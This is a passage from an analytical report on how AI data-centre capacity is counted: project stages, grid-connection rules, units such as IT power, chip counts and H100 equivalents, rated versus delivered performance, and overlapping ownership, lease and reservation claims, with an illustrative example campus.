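| SemiAnalysis, October 2026 | Apparently worldwide | Under construction, any opening date | 60 GW |

Opening dates probably explain most of the range. Sightline and Jefferies counted only buildings due in 2026, while the two largest figures include sites that will open in later years. The counts were also made months apart, in a year when builders were starting new sites quickly.

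Size limits exclude different projects from each list. Asianet Newsable's *Data centre demand far outpaces supply amid AI acceleration* gives a Jefferies figure of 8.9 gigawatts opening in 2025. Sightline found almost six, perhaps partly because it leaves out projects of 50 megawatts or less. Whether a project meets a size limit can also depend on whether the list uses IT power or facility power. One building of the example campus has 100 megawatts of IT power and 130 megawatts of facility power, so a list of projects "over 100 megawatts" would include it only if the list used facility power.

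Publishers rarely specify which kind of power they mean, but differences in project stage affect the totals more than differences in the kind of power. In Texas, JLL counted 6.5 gigawatts under development, Cleanview counted about 27 gigawatts of plans, and ERCOT had requests for more than 410 gigawatts, over 60 times JLL's figure. All three figures date from the first four months of 2026.

The share of capacity that builders have started depends on which buildings the analyst includes. At the example campus, eight buildings are not yet operational and work has begun on four of them, so the share is half of the unfinished capacity. It rises to two-thirds if the analyst leaves out the two planned buildings. The started and operational buildings together make up 60 per cent of the whole campus.

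A list limited to projects with visible construction leaves out most speculative projects, but also sound ones that have not broken ground. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites that are under construction or expanding, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Those sites have 17 gigawatts of capacity now and would have 50 when complete. Because building work has begun at all of them, that 50 gigawatts is much more likely to be built than 50 gigawatts announced only in press releases.

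### Why announcements run high

Jefferies warned that developers often ask several utilities to supply the same project, and that each utility then adds the full amount to its forecast. If the owner of the example campus asked three utilities for 1,300 megawatts each, their queues would show a total of 3,900 megawatts, at least 2,600 of which would never be needed. Asking more than one utility is a reasonable precaution for the developer, because waits for a grid connection reach seven years in some places.

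Developers also announce several sites at once to see which clears local rules and gets power first. These are harder to remove from a forecast than duplicate requests, because each site has its own land and application. The only sign that they compete may be an undisclosed customer they share.

Maguire's column suggests that some developers deliberately inflate the size of their planned projects, because a larger project may qualify for local government support and gives them more to bargain with over zoning. Any later reduction would count as a shortfall even if the developer built exactly what it had intended.

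Some projects are announced before they have a customer. In June 2025 APR Energy announced a possible 400-megawatt campus in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for developers and tenants. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news of it a year later. But a project without a tenant is not always in trouble. JLL found that customers had already committed to 92 per cent of the capacity under construction, and JLL managing director Curt Holcomb said some owners of the rest were waiting to sign tenants because they could get a higher rent closer to completion.

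SemiAnalysis treats a project as past its riskiest phase when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. This test is looser than the one for the approved stage, since a site with land and permits but no defined power supply would pass.

### How grid operators test a request

Grid operators have started to make applicants prove that they are serious, because planning for every request would mean building lines and substations that nobody uses, at other customers' expense. Planning for too few would leave real data centres without power.

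The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates electricity transmission between states. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large electricity users ("large loads") or propose new ones. FERC left each region to define "large load", and the states kept their authority over retail sales. The six orders are largely identical in substance, according to McGuireWoods' *FERC Issues Section 206 Show Cause Orders Directing All Six RTOs/ISOs* (2026).

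Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026) describes FERC's order to PJM, which runs the grid across much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest. FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The applicant would pay a non-refundable fee, then meet requirements, such as project milestones or financial commitments, that become stricter at each phase of the study. It would also have to disclose any "substantially similar" request still pending for the same customer.

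The disclosure rule addresses duplicate requests, but developers often hold land through shell companies. An operator may therefore not recognise two applications from differently named companies as the same project.

FERC also wants the customer to sign a cost recovery agreement, committing it to pay for grid upgrades even if the project fails or uses less power than expected. The minimum payment would normally depend on the megawatts requested, so it would penalise inflated requests as well as abandoned ones. PJM would have to publish the total of proposed large loads in a searchable form.

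Regulators can reject the conditions that grid operators set. In October, FERC rejected most of a separate PJM plan to cut off large loads that had no matching new power plants. It held that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

Grid operators replied to FERC's June orders in November. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review. FERC had suggested 60 to 90 days for studying a large user's request alone. All six operators had filed proposals by 1 December, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) compares them. PJM would enter existing large loads in a registry and study any increase above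 that baseline. MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, proposed standard cost recovery agreements and a public dashboard. New England's operator would charge customers a fee for leaving. These are still proposals, and PJM asked for several of its changes to take effect on 16 March 2027.

The Southwest Power Pool, which covers part of the central United States, chose to limit how much other customers would contribute to upgrades. For each delivery point, they would share costs up to $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less. A request reaches the $25 million limit at 50 megawatts, so the example campus would get no more shared funding for 1,300 megawatts at one delivery point than for 50. Its owner would pay the rest over as long as 40 years and would gain nothing by exaggerating the request.

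Texas, which has its own grid, passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to regulate new loads of 75 megawatts or more. The law requires developers to prove they control the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000, and disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas, but not in other states. The fee is very small compared with the cost of a data centre, at about $77 per megawatt for the example campus. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings slowed after the law introduced these tests. Even so, in April 2026 they classed 311 gigawatts of ERCOT's queue as phantom demand, compared with the state's record peak of about 85 gigawatts.

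There is better evidence that larger sums change developers' behaviour. After Ohio Power introduced a special tariff for large loads, its pipeline fell from more than 30 gigawatts to 13, according to BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026). Some of the projects that left may have been serious, because their developers could have moved to a state with cheaper terms. BloombergNEF found little evidence so far that strict maturity requirements speed up connections, or that Texas's new method of studying requests in batches has helped.

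Britain replaced its first-come, first-served queue for grid connections with a test of readiness. Under the reform the energy regulator Ofgem approved in April 2025, a project receives only an indicative connection date until it passes a second gate, which requires progress such as secured land rights. Power plants and batteries must also fit the government's clean electricity plan. That plan sets no such limit for data centres, so the reform filters demand less strictly than supply.

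These processes differ in how much they require before a megawatt becomes reasonably certain. The last column gives the closest equivalent to firm load in each process.

| Process | Main tests | Firm load |
|---|---|---|
| FERC's June orders | Fee, rising milestones or payments, disclosure of similar requests | Megawatts covered by a signed cost recovery agreement |
| PJM's proposal | Registry of existing loads, yearly study of increases | Registered load, plus increases that pass the study |
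| Texas | Site control, study fee, disclosure of similar requests in the state | Load with ERCOT's approval to energise |
| Britain | Land rights and other evidence of readiness | Projects with a confirmed date after the second gate |

A rule based on signed agreements would count eight buildings at the example campus, or 1,040 megawatts of facility power, if their power agreements covered the upgrades. A rule based on ERCOT's approval to energise would count only the three buildings with power, or 390 megawatts.

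Grid operators also use "firm" to describe service that lets a customer draw its agreed power at any time. They can cut off customers with non-firm service when the grid is short of power. PJM has proposed both kinds for large loads. Customers who accept cuts could connect sooner, but they would have to reduce their use within five minutes of an instruction. The first failure to do so would bring a 120-day suspension, and a second would end the service. A data centre can therefore be fully operational on non-firm power, and reports that describe megawatts as "firm" should specify which meaning applies.

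### A weighted total for the example campus

Analysts often combine the stages into one number by multiplying the capacity at each stage by the chance that it will be built and adding the results. The weights below are invented, and each is the assumed chance that a building at that stage will ever become operational.

| Stage | IT power (MW) | Invented weight | Weighted IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
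| Planned | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Approved | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Under construction | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| Energised | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Operational | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| **Whole campus** | **1,000** | | **710** |

The average over possible outcomes is 710 megawatts, or 923 megawatts at facility power. This is more useful than either the 1,000 megawatts in the owner's plans or the 200 that are running, but it does not show how far apart the outcomes are. The campus can never have exactly 710 megawatts, because each building adds 100.

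The spread depends on whether the buildings succeed or fail together. Buildings on one campus usually share a developer, a lender and a power supply, so it is a poor assumption that their fates are independent. If they were, the chance that none of the seven unfinished, unpowered buildings would open, leaving the campus at 300 megawatts, would be about 1 in 6,250. If instead a single setback would stop the planned buildings first, then the approved ones, and in the worst case those under construction, the same weights give these outcomes.

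| Campus eventually has | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 20% |
| 800 MW | 30% |
| 600 MW | 40% |
| 300 MW | 10% |

The average is still 710 megawatts, but there is now a one in ten chance that only 300 megawatts get built. A lender would want to know that, and so would a utility deciding whether to build a substation for the whole campus.

A weighted total also needs a deadline. The weights above apply to buildings that open at any time. If buildings had to open by the end of 2027, the invented weights might be zero for planned buildings, 10 per cent for approved ones and 60 per cent for those under construction, and the total would fall to 500 megawatts. Sightline's forecast for 2026 differs in the same way from the later claim that half of announced American capacity will never be built, because a project can miss its year and still open.

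Duplicate requests inflate the total even when the weights are right for each project. If the owner had asked three utilities to supply the two planned buildings, and an analyst gave each request a 20 per cent chance, those buildings would add 120 megawatts to the total instead of 40.

The weight given to planned capacity has little effect on a forecast for a single campus, where most of the capacity is past the planning stage, but it can determine the forecast for a grid connection queue. Raising the weight on ERCOT's 410 gigawatts of requests from 5 to 10 per cent would add about 20 gigawatts to the forecast, roughly a quarter of Texas's record demand. No published completion rate is precise enough to choose between those two weights, so an analyst who publishes a weighted total should also give the capacity at each stage and the weights used.

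## Units of capacity: power, chips and H100 equivalents

Two totals that treat project stages the same way are still not comparable if they use different units. The table lists the four units in common use, the purpose each suits best, and the size of the example campus's two operational buildings in each unit.

| Unit | What it measures | Best use | Two operational buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility power | The most electricity the whole site can draw | Planning the grid | 260 MW |
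| IT power | The part available to servers, storage and networking | Comparing sites | 200 MW |
| Chip count | Accelerators physically present | Tracking supply and orders | About 115,000 |
| H100 equivalents | Peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100 | Comparing computing ability | About 287,000 |

### Facility power and IT power

Epoch AI converts between the two kinds of power with a single factor:

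Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

PUE stands for power usage effectiveness. Operators usually publish average PUE, which is the energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Peak PUE is the facility's power capacity divided by the power capacity of its IT equipment. It tends to be slightly higher than the average because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, but Epoch AI assumes a peak of 1.2 for Google, Amazon and other very large cloud companies. It assumes 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value.

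Someone who knew only that the two operational buildings have 260 megawatts of facility power would therefore estimate their IT power at between 186 and 217 megawatts. Their actual IT power is 200 megawatts, so guessing the peak PUE causes an error of only 7 or 8 per cent.

Facility power can be a misleading way to compare sites because it includes the electricity used for cooling. Air cooling tends to use more electricity than evaporative cooling. A building with 100 megawatts of computers might need 120 megawatts in total with an efficient cooling system and 140 with a less efficient one. Its facility power would be a sixth higher with the less efficient system, although it could hold the same chips.

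The rating of a site's electrical equipment can overstate the site's capacity, just as the size of its grid connection can. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, describe a small installation in Shanghai with ten servers and 80 chips. Its supply equipment was designed for 180 kilowatts, but the IT equipment drew only about 54.5. If the site actually used 180 kilowatts, its PUE would be 3.3, more than twice the 1.5 that a Chinese national standard allows. The researchers concluded that the 180 kilowatts included room for expansion. Even so, their abstract uses it to calculate power per unit of computing, which gives 3.02 kilowatts instead of the 0.92 based on measured IT power.

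### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at a site from its IT power:

Chip quantity = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum rated draw of the accelerator alone. The server overhead accounts for the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside the server. The IT overhead accounts for equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, based on expert advice and the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack-sized server with 72 chips. It calculates the server overhead for Nvidia chips from data sheets. For other companies' chips, it uses a single factor of 1.74 for both overheads, also derived from the GB200 NVL72.

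A combined factor of 1.74 implies a server overhead of about 1.53. For every 1,000 watts a chip at the example campus draws, the rest of its server draws about 530 watts and other IT equipment about 210. At a peak PUE of 1.3, cooling and losses add about 520 watts more, so the grid must supply about 2,260 watts for each 1,000-watt chip.

The two operational buildings have 200,000 kilowatts of IT power. Dividing that by 1.74 kilowatts per chip gives about 115,000 chips. At 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) per chip, that is about 287,000 H100e. The next table shows how the result changes with different calculations.

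| Calculation | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Two operational buildings, from 200 MW of IT power | 115,000 | 287,000 |
| The same buildings, with 260 MW of facility power mistaken for IT power | 149,000 | 374,000 |
| The same buildings, with both overheads left out | 200,000 | 500,000 |
| Two operational buildings plus the 29,000 chips in the half-filled one | 144,000 | 359,000 |
| All three buildings with power, as if full | 172,000 | 431,000 |
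| Whole campus, if the owner finishes it | 575,000 | 1,437,000 |

Mistaking facility power for IT power overstates the computing capacity by 30 per cent. Counting the chips in the half-filled building adds 25 per cent, which is correct if the owner describes the figure as installed chips. The two results differ by only 4 per cent, so a reader who saw just one couldn't tell whether it was the error or the legitimate count unless its power boundary and project stage were stated. The largest overstatement comes from dividing a site's megawatts by the wattage on a chip's data sheet, which ignores the power used by everything else in the server and the building.

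The type of chip matters as much as any of these errors. An H100 draws 700 watts. At the same overheads, 200 megawatts could power about 164,000 H100s, or 164,000 H100e. The example campus gets 75 per cent more computing from the same electricity because its chips are newer. Two sites with equal IT power can therefore differ greatly in computing capacity, and the older one may cost more to run.

Outsiders often have to guess the type of chip. Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which chips each company owns, allowing three months between a chip's sale and its use. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, the H100's successor. For a Google building that opened in the first quarter of 2026, it assumes a mix of two generations of Google's TPUs. Power estimates for sites measured from satellite images are usually accurate to within a factor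 of 1.4, and any error in the guessed chip type adds to that uncertainty.

Owners can report a plain chip count without a formula, and it is the best unit for suppliers, lenders and export officials, who deal in orders and shipments. It stops being useful when it is mixed with H100 equivalents. State of AI's *Compute Index* has a list headed "Hopper GPU count", after the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200. Most entries are physical chips, such as the 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s at SpaceXAI's Colossus 1. But Tesla's entry, about 66,000, is in H100 equivalents, so its number of physical chips could be quite different.

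### From chips to H100 equivalents

Epoch AI calculates H100 equivalents in two steps:

Performance = chip quantity × operations per second per chip

H100e = performance ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor for H100 equivalents is the H100's peak speed, 1,979 trillion operations per second. An operation is one addition or multiplication of 8-bit numbers, and the speed excludes a shortcut called sparsity. The choice of 8-bit numbers and the exclusion of sparsity both greatly affect the result.

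Computers can store a number in 32 bits, 16, 8 or fewer. Shorter formats are less precise, but chips process them faster. FP32, FP16 and FP8 are the 32-, 16- and 8-bit versions of the floating-point format, which can represent both very large and very small numbers. Epoch AI uses FP8 because, as far as it knows, most of the largest training runs use it. Companies running a finished model are more likely to use 4-bit whole numbers.

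Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second in FP8, 989 trillion in FP16 and 67 trillion in FP32. FP32 is much slower because the specialised units that handle the shorter formats don't do full FP32 arithmetic, so slower parts of the chip do it.

The number of H100 equivalents (H100e) depends on the number format used for the comparison, because chips don't all slow down in the same proportions. AMD's MI300X is worth about 1.3 H100s in both FP8 and FP16, but Nvidia's ratings make a B200 worth about 2.5 H100s in FP8 and only 1.2 in FP32. A company with 50,000 B200s could correctly report 125,000 H100e in FP8 or 60,000 in FP32. FP8 is the better choice for AI because almost nobody trains a large model entirely in FP32.

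Analysts also make errors when they compare the chip's rating in one number format with the H100's in another. The example campus's chip has an FP8 rating of about 4,950 trillion operations per second, and its FP16 rating would be about half that. Dividing the FP16 rating by the H100's FP8 rating gives only 1.25 H100e per chip, or 144,000 H100e for the two operational buildings.

Sparsity can cause an equally large error in the other direction. If a developer has set half the numbers in a model to zero in a regular pattern, some chips can skip the multiplications that involve them and finish in half the time. Few developers do this, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia normally publishes speeds "with sparsity", which are double the speeds that apply to most uses. Nvidia's data sheet accordingly gives 3,958 trillion for the H100 in FP8. An analyst who halved the H100's figure but forgot to halve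 the other chip's would calculate 575,000 H100e for the two buildings. The two errors give results that differ by a factor of four for the same 115,000 chips.

### Memory

H100 equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but a chip also has to read the numbers it works on from memory. When a language model writes text, the chip reads a large part of the model from memory for every word or word fragment, so memory speed often limits how fast the model can respond. Training usually does more arithmetic for each number read, so arithmetic speed is a better guide to training speed than to response speed.

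The difference is greatest for chips that manufacturers designed for China under US export rules that limited arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308X keep large, fast memories but do arithmetic far more slowly than the chips they derive from. The table uses specifications that Li and colleagues collected, mostly from manufacturers. The last column is their own score, which gives weight to memory.

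| Chip | FP16 speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (GB per second) | H100e by arithmetic | Li and colleagues' score from specifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4,800 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | 5,300 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| MI308X | 233 | 192 | 5,300 | 0.24 | 1.12 |

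Measured by arithmetic, the H200 is no better than the H100, although it has 76 per cent more memory and reads it 43 per cent faster. A stock of 100,000 H20s counts as 15,000 H100e by arithmetic and 75,000 by the weighted score. Chip counts can also mislead. An H20 draws 400 watts, so 200 megawatts could power two and a half times as many H20s as the example campus has chips in its two operational buildings. Those H20s would do about 15 per cent as much arithmetic in total.

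Li and colleagues calculate a weighted score by comparing each chip with the H100 on five measures and adding up the results. Arithmetic speed counts for 35 per cent, memory speed 25, memory size 20, the speed of links between chips 15 and energy efficiency 5. They acknowledge that these initial weights come from industry experience and have no reproducible basis. Adding the results also lets a strength in one measure offset a total failure in another. A chip that had the H20's memory and links but could do no arithmetic would still score 0.69.

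Companies could avoid choosing weights by reporting two separate figures. A company with 100,000 H20s could report 15,000 H100e by arithmetic speed and 119,000 by memory speed. Anyone could recompute both from the chip's specifications. Readers interested in training could use the arithmetic figure, and those interested in serving customers could use both.

### What "50,000 GB200" means

Some claims are ambiguous even about the number of chips. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip", a single module that contains two B200 accelerators and an ordinary processor. The GB200 NVL72 is a server that holds 36 superchips, and therefore 72 B200s. "50,000 GB200" could mean 50,000 superchips, accelerators or servers.

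| Reading of "50,000 GB200" | B200 chips | H100e at 2.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 individual accelerators | 50,000 | 125,000 |
| 50,000 superchips | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 50,000 NVL72 servers | 3,600,000 | 9,000,000 |

Epoch AI has found that when industry sources write something like "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s. This is the smallest of the three possible GPU counts, even though the product's name suggests a larger number. Epoch compares several sources before deciding which count is meant.

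A site's power can often show which unit a company is counting. Each 72-chip rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, so 50,000 B200s need at least 69 megawatts and 100,000 need at least 139 megawatts. If the site has 100 megawatts of IT power, the claim can only mean 50,000 accelerators. No claim about a single site today can mean 50,000 full servers, because they would need at least 5 gigawatts. A company can prevent the confusion by writing "50,000 B200 accelerators".

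### Chinese statistics and other standard units

China's national statistics measure computing capacity in exaflops (EFLOPS), where one exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. Li and colleagues explain that operators must report every quarter, and that they rate both ordinary processors and AI chips by their theoretical peak speed in FP32. This makes the totals consistent but hard to compare with figures from elsewhere. One exaflop takes about 15,000 H100s in FP32, 1,000 in FP16 and 500 in FP8.

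If the example campus's chip slowed down at higher precision in the same proportions as the H100, the two operational buildings would have about 569 exaflops in FP8, 284 in FP16 and 19 in FP32. The FP32 figure would probably be lower for a real chip of this kind, since the B200 improves on the H100 much less in FP32 than in FP8. Comparing an American FP8 total with a Chinese FP32 total without converting makes the Chinese capacity look about 30 times too small.

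Chinese statistics also count data centres in standard racks, a unit of power equal to 2.5 kilowatts. One rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws more power than 40 standard racks. The two operational buildings would count as 80,000 standard racks by IT power, or 104,000 if the operator counted facility power, but their chips would fit into about 1,600 physical racks of 72.

Financial exchanges need a unit so that buyers and sellers can agree on a price in advance. In May 2026 the US exchange operator CME Group and Silicon Data, a firm that tracks chip rental prices, announced futures contracts for computing. According to Li and colleagues, the announcement used a "standardized compute unit" equal to one H100 working in FP16 for an hour, with fixed conversion rates for other chips.

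CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (August 2026) avoids conversion between chips by setting out separate contracts for the H100 and the B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for an average month. A GPU-hour relates to a chip as a megawatt-hour relates to a megawatt. The operational buildings at the example campus could supply at most 84 million chip-hours in a month, but this is a quantity of work and can't be added to a capacity figure.

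With separate contracts, market prices, not the exchange, determine how many H100s a B200 is worth. If the B200 rented for twice as much, renters would be valuing it at about two H100s, taking into account memory and everything else. The price ratio would also reflect temporary shortages of either chip. CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* says that the prices come only from smaller cloud companies, not the largest ones.

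The exchange had planned to start trading the contracts on 5 October, but US regulators extended their review by at least 60 days, so trading can't begin until early 2027, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. The regulators worry that rental prices are opaque and that the few chip suppliers could manipulate them.

Several other groups have proposed units, and Li and colleagues found at least five different ones called "SCU". One, by Erick Kohlenberg, is a weighted sum of a chip's arithmetic speed (50 per cent), memory size (20 per cent), memory speed (20 per cent) and processor speed (10 per cent). It adds the raw numbers, which are in different units, so each measure's share of the score depends on its unit as well as its weight. Memory speed makes up 56 per cent of the H100's score when stated in gigabytes per second, but would make up almost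 none in terabytes per second.

Another proposed unit represents 20 kilowatt-hours of certified, delivered computing. It is easy to meter, but it rewards inefficiency. If only the chips' power is counted, 20 kilowatt-hours would run an H100 for about 29 hours. The same energy would provide the equivalent of 50 H100-hours on the example campus's chips.

Any unit tied to one product also becomes dated. Amazon once measured its cloud servers against a processor from 2006 or 2007, and moved to counting virtual processors as hardware changed. The H100 will become just as dated, but old and new figures will remain comparable as long as the divisor stays fixed at 1.979 × 10¹⁵.

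### Rated and delivered performance

All these conversions use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish, but chips run slower in practice. Li and colleagues compared scores they calculated from specifications with scores from their company's benchmarks and workloads, both relative to the H100.

| Chip | Score from specifications | Measured score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 1.26 | 1.14 | +10.5% |
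| AMD MI300X | 1.55 | 0.89 | +74.2% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.51 | 0.74 | −31.1% |
| Muxi Xiyun C500 | 0.47 | 0.68 | −30.9% |

The largest gap is for AMD's MI300X, whose specification score is 74 per cent higher than its measured score. This figure is unrelated to the 1.74 overhead factor. One MI300X is equivalent to three Ascend 910Bs by specifications, but to only 1.2 by measured performance. If these measurements are right, specifications can badly distort comparisons between manufacturers.

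There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The researchers work for KunlunMeta, a Shanghai company whose computing network uses the unit they propose, and they present the gap as evidence that the industry needs such a unit. They have not published the benchmark records, and they state that outsiders can't recompute the measured scores from specifications. They checked the MI300X's main specifications against AMD's, so a wrong input is unlikely to explain the gap. It could still come from the choice of workloads, the quality of the software or errors in the benchmarks.

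Their formula also accounts for part of the gap. The MI300X has 2.4 times as much memory as the H100, and the weighted score counts the extra memory whether or not a workload uses it. Judged on arithmetic speed alone, the chip is worth 1.32 H100s, which is 48 per cent above the measured score, compared with 74 per cent for the weighted score.

The two Chinese chips measured better than their specifications suggest. Every score is relative to the H100, so the H100 may have fallen further short of its peak arithmetic speed on the same work than the Chinese chips did. The weights may also undervalue something the Chinese chips do well. The specifications themselves are uncertain, since Huawei has never published chip-level figures for the 910B and its arithmetic speed is an outside estimate from a teardown.

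Connecting many chips causes further losses that no chip's data sheet covers. Chips that share a job have to wait while they exchange results. In a server with eight H100s, Li and colleagues measured 87 to 93 per cent of ideal scaling in one common kind of exchange, with better scaling for larger messages. Overheating and faults also slow chips down. Dina (2026) points out in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that even clusters of identical chips produce different amounts of work because their owners connect and configure them differently.

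Some chips sit idle. Li and colleagues summarise a study in which Alibaba's engineers examined six months of records from 155,410 of the company's chips. Many idle chips were unusable because they were scattered across machines, lacked CPUs to support them or sat in the wrong part of the network. Safety reserves reduced the share of chips allocated to jobs to 68 per cent, and a new scheduling system raised it to 93 per cent. Allocated chips may still spend much of their time waiting, so the share of peak speed that Alibaba used was probably lower than the share of chips it allocated.

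Companies should nevertheless report rated capacity as the main figure, because anyone who knows the chip model and number can recompute it. Delivered performance varies with the workload and software and from month to month, so a company could choose whichever test suited it. A company that also publishes a delivered figure should name the workload and the period. A Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2026 defines methods for measuring both.

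## Owned, leased and reserved capacity

The landlord, the chip owner, the cloud provider that runs the chips and the AI developer that uses them can all truthfully report the same megawatt. Suppose a landlord owns the example campus, a cloud company rents the buildings and installs its own chips, and an AI developer pays to use those chips. Each can report 200 megawatts of operational IT power, so a reader who adds up the three reports would count 600 megawatts instead of 200.

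### Four kinds of claim

Companies use the names of these arrangements loosely. Elon Musk described SpaceX's deal to supply Anthropic with compute as a lease, while SpaceX's share prospectus calls the contracts "Cloud Services Agreements". The definitions here depend on what a company can do with the capacity, whatever the contract is called.

| Claim | What the company has | What a bare figure leaves open |
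|---|---|---|
| Owned | The building or the chips, on its own balance sheet | Whether somebody else uses them |
| Leased | Exclusive use of a particular building or set of chips for a fixed term | When the term ends |
| Reserved | A provider's promise of a set amount of computing, on machines the provider runs | Whether either side can end the promise early |
| Option | A right to take more capacity later, with no duty to do so | Whether anyone will build or use it |

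A company can lease the building and own the chips, or the reverse, so the owned and leased lines need to specify which of the two they cover. Anthropic has begun leasing chips directly and housing them in data centres that others operate for it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). It has separate commitments for the chips and the space, so adding the megawatts from both would count the same capacity twice in Anthropic's total.

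The balance-sheet test settles some cases in which ownership is unclear. SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), an amended prospectus, lists debts for AI equipment recorded as "failed sale-leasebacks". In these deals, a company sells equipment to a financier and rents it back on terms that accountants treat as a loan. The financier may hold the legal title, but the equipment stays on SpaceX's balance sheet, so SpaceX would report it as owned.

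### "Up to 5 gigawatts"

In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity. It committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years and expected nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. It did not state a minimum number of gigawatts.

As a rough check, $100 billion would build and equip about 2.6 gigawatts at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Amazon's own chips cost less than Nvidia's, which would raise that figure, but Anthropic's payments also have to cover electricity, replacement chips and Amazon's profit. The 5 gigawatts therefore looks like a ceiling. The announcement would have been clearer if it had given the committed amount before the ceiling.

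The words "up to" also tend to disappear as a figure is repeated. In July 2025 Oracle and OpenAI agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of data centres. OpenAI added the 4.5 gigawatts to the capacity of its Abilene campus and described the total as over 5 gigawatts "under development", as R&D World reported.

A backer may also commit to only part of a project. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports that Nvidia's support covers only the first phase of OpenAI's Ohio lease, about half of the 8GW in the headline.

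### Abilene

Lancium, a former cryptocurrency miner, owns the land under the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. It leased the site to the developer Crusoe, which planned data centres there for Oracle to rent. Oracle obtains and runs the computers that OpenAI uses, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*.

Oracle and OpenAI had discussed adding 600 megawatts to the campus's eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the plan. Social media accounts shortened this to "canceled", and Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect". Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) shows that Bloomberg's report concerned an expansion lease the companies had never finalised, while Oracle was defending the eight buildings and the separate 4.5-gigawatt agreement.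 The 600 megawatts were never leased or reserved by the definitions above.

Later that month Microsoft took over the expansion. It will have two buildings and a 900-megawatt power plant next to the OpenAI campus, bringing the total to ten buildings and 2.1 gigawatts, according to WTOP News' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026). An analyst who had credited the expansion to OpenAI would have to remove it from OpenAI's total before adding it to Microsoft's.

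| Company | Role | Gigawatts it could report |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the land under the first eight buildings | 1.2 |
| Crusoe | Develops all ten buildings | 2.1 |
| Oracle | Owns and runs the chips in eight buildings | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | Uses the chips in eight buildings | 1.2 |
| Microsoft | Will use the other two buildings | 0.9 |
| **Sum of the reports** | | **6.6** |

The reported capacities add up to more than three times the 2.1 gigawatts on the ground, and even the 2.1 figure may be too high, because the 0.9 gigawatts for Microsoft matches the output of its power plant. Under the IEA's sizing rule for on-site gas plants, a 900-megawatt plant would suit buildings that draw 530 to 690 megawatts. The expansion that OpenAI turned down was 600 megawatts, which is within that range.

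Oracle's other capacity has the same problem. In March 2026 the company said it had finished leasing 4.5 gigawatts to meet its commitments to OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). The landlords, Oracle and OpenAI can each report the same 4.5 gigawatts, so adding their figures would give 13.5 gigawatts.

### Colossus

SpaceX owns two data-centre sites near Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and gave their combined capacity as about 1 gigawatt in the spring of 2026. On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which has more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic*. Adding the two companies' figures would count Colossus 1 twice and give a total of about 1.3 gigawatts instead of 1.

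Two weeks later, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total in its headline. But Willison (2026) pointed out that, under the terms in the prospectus, either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Anthropic was therefore committed to only the next three months of payments at any time, or at most $3.75 billion.

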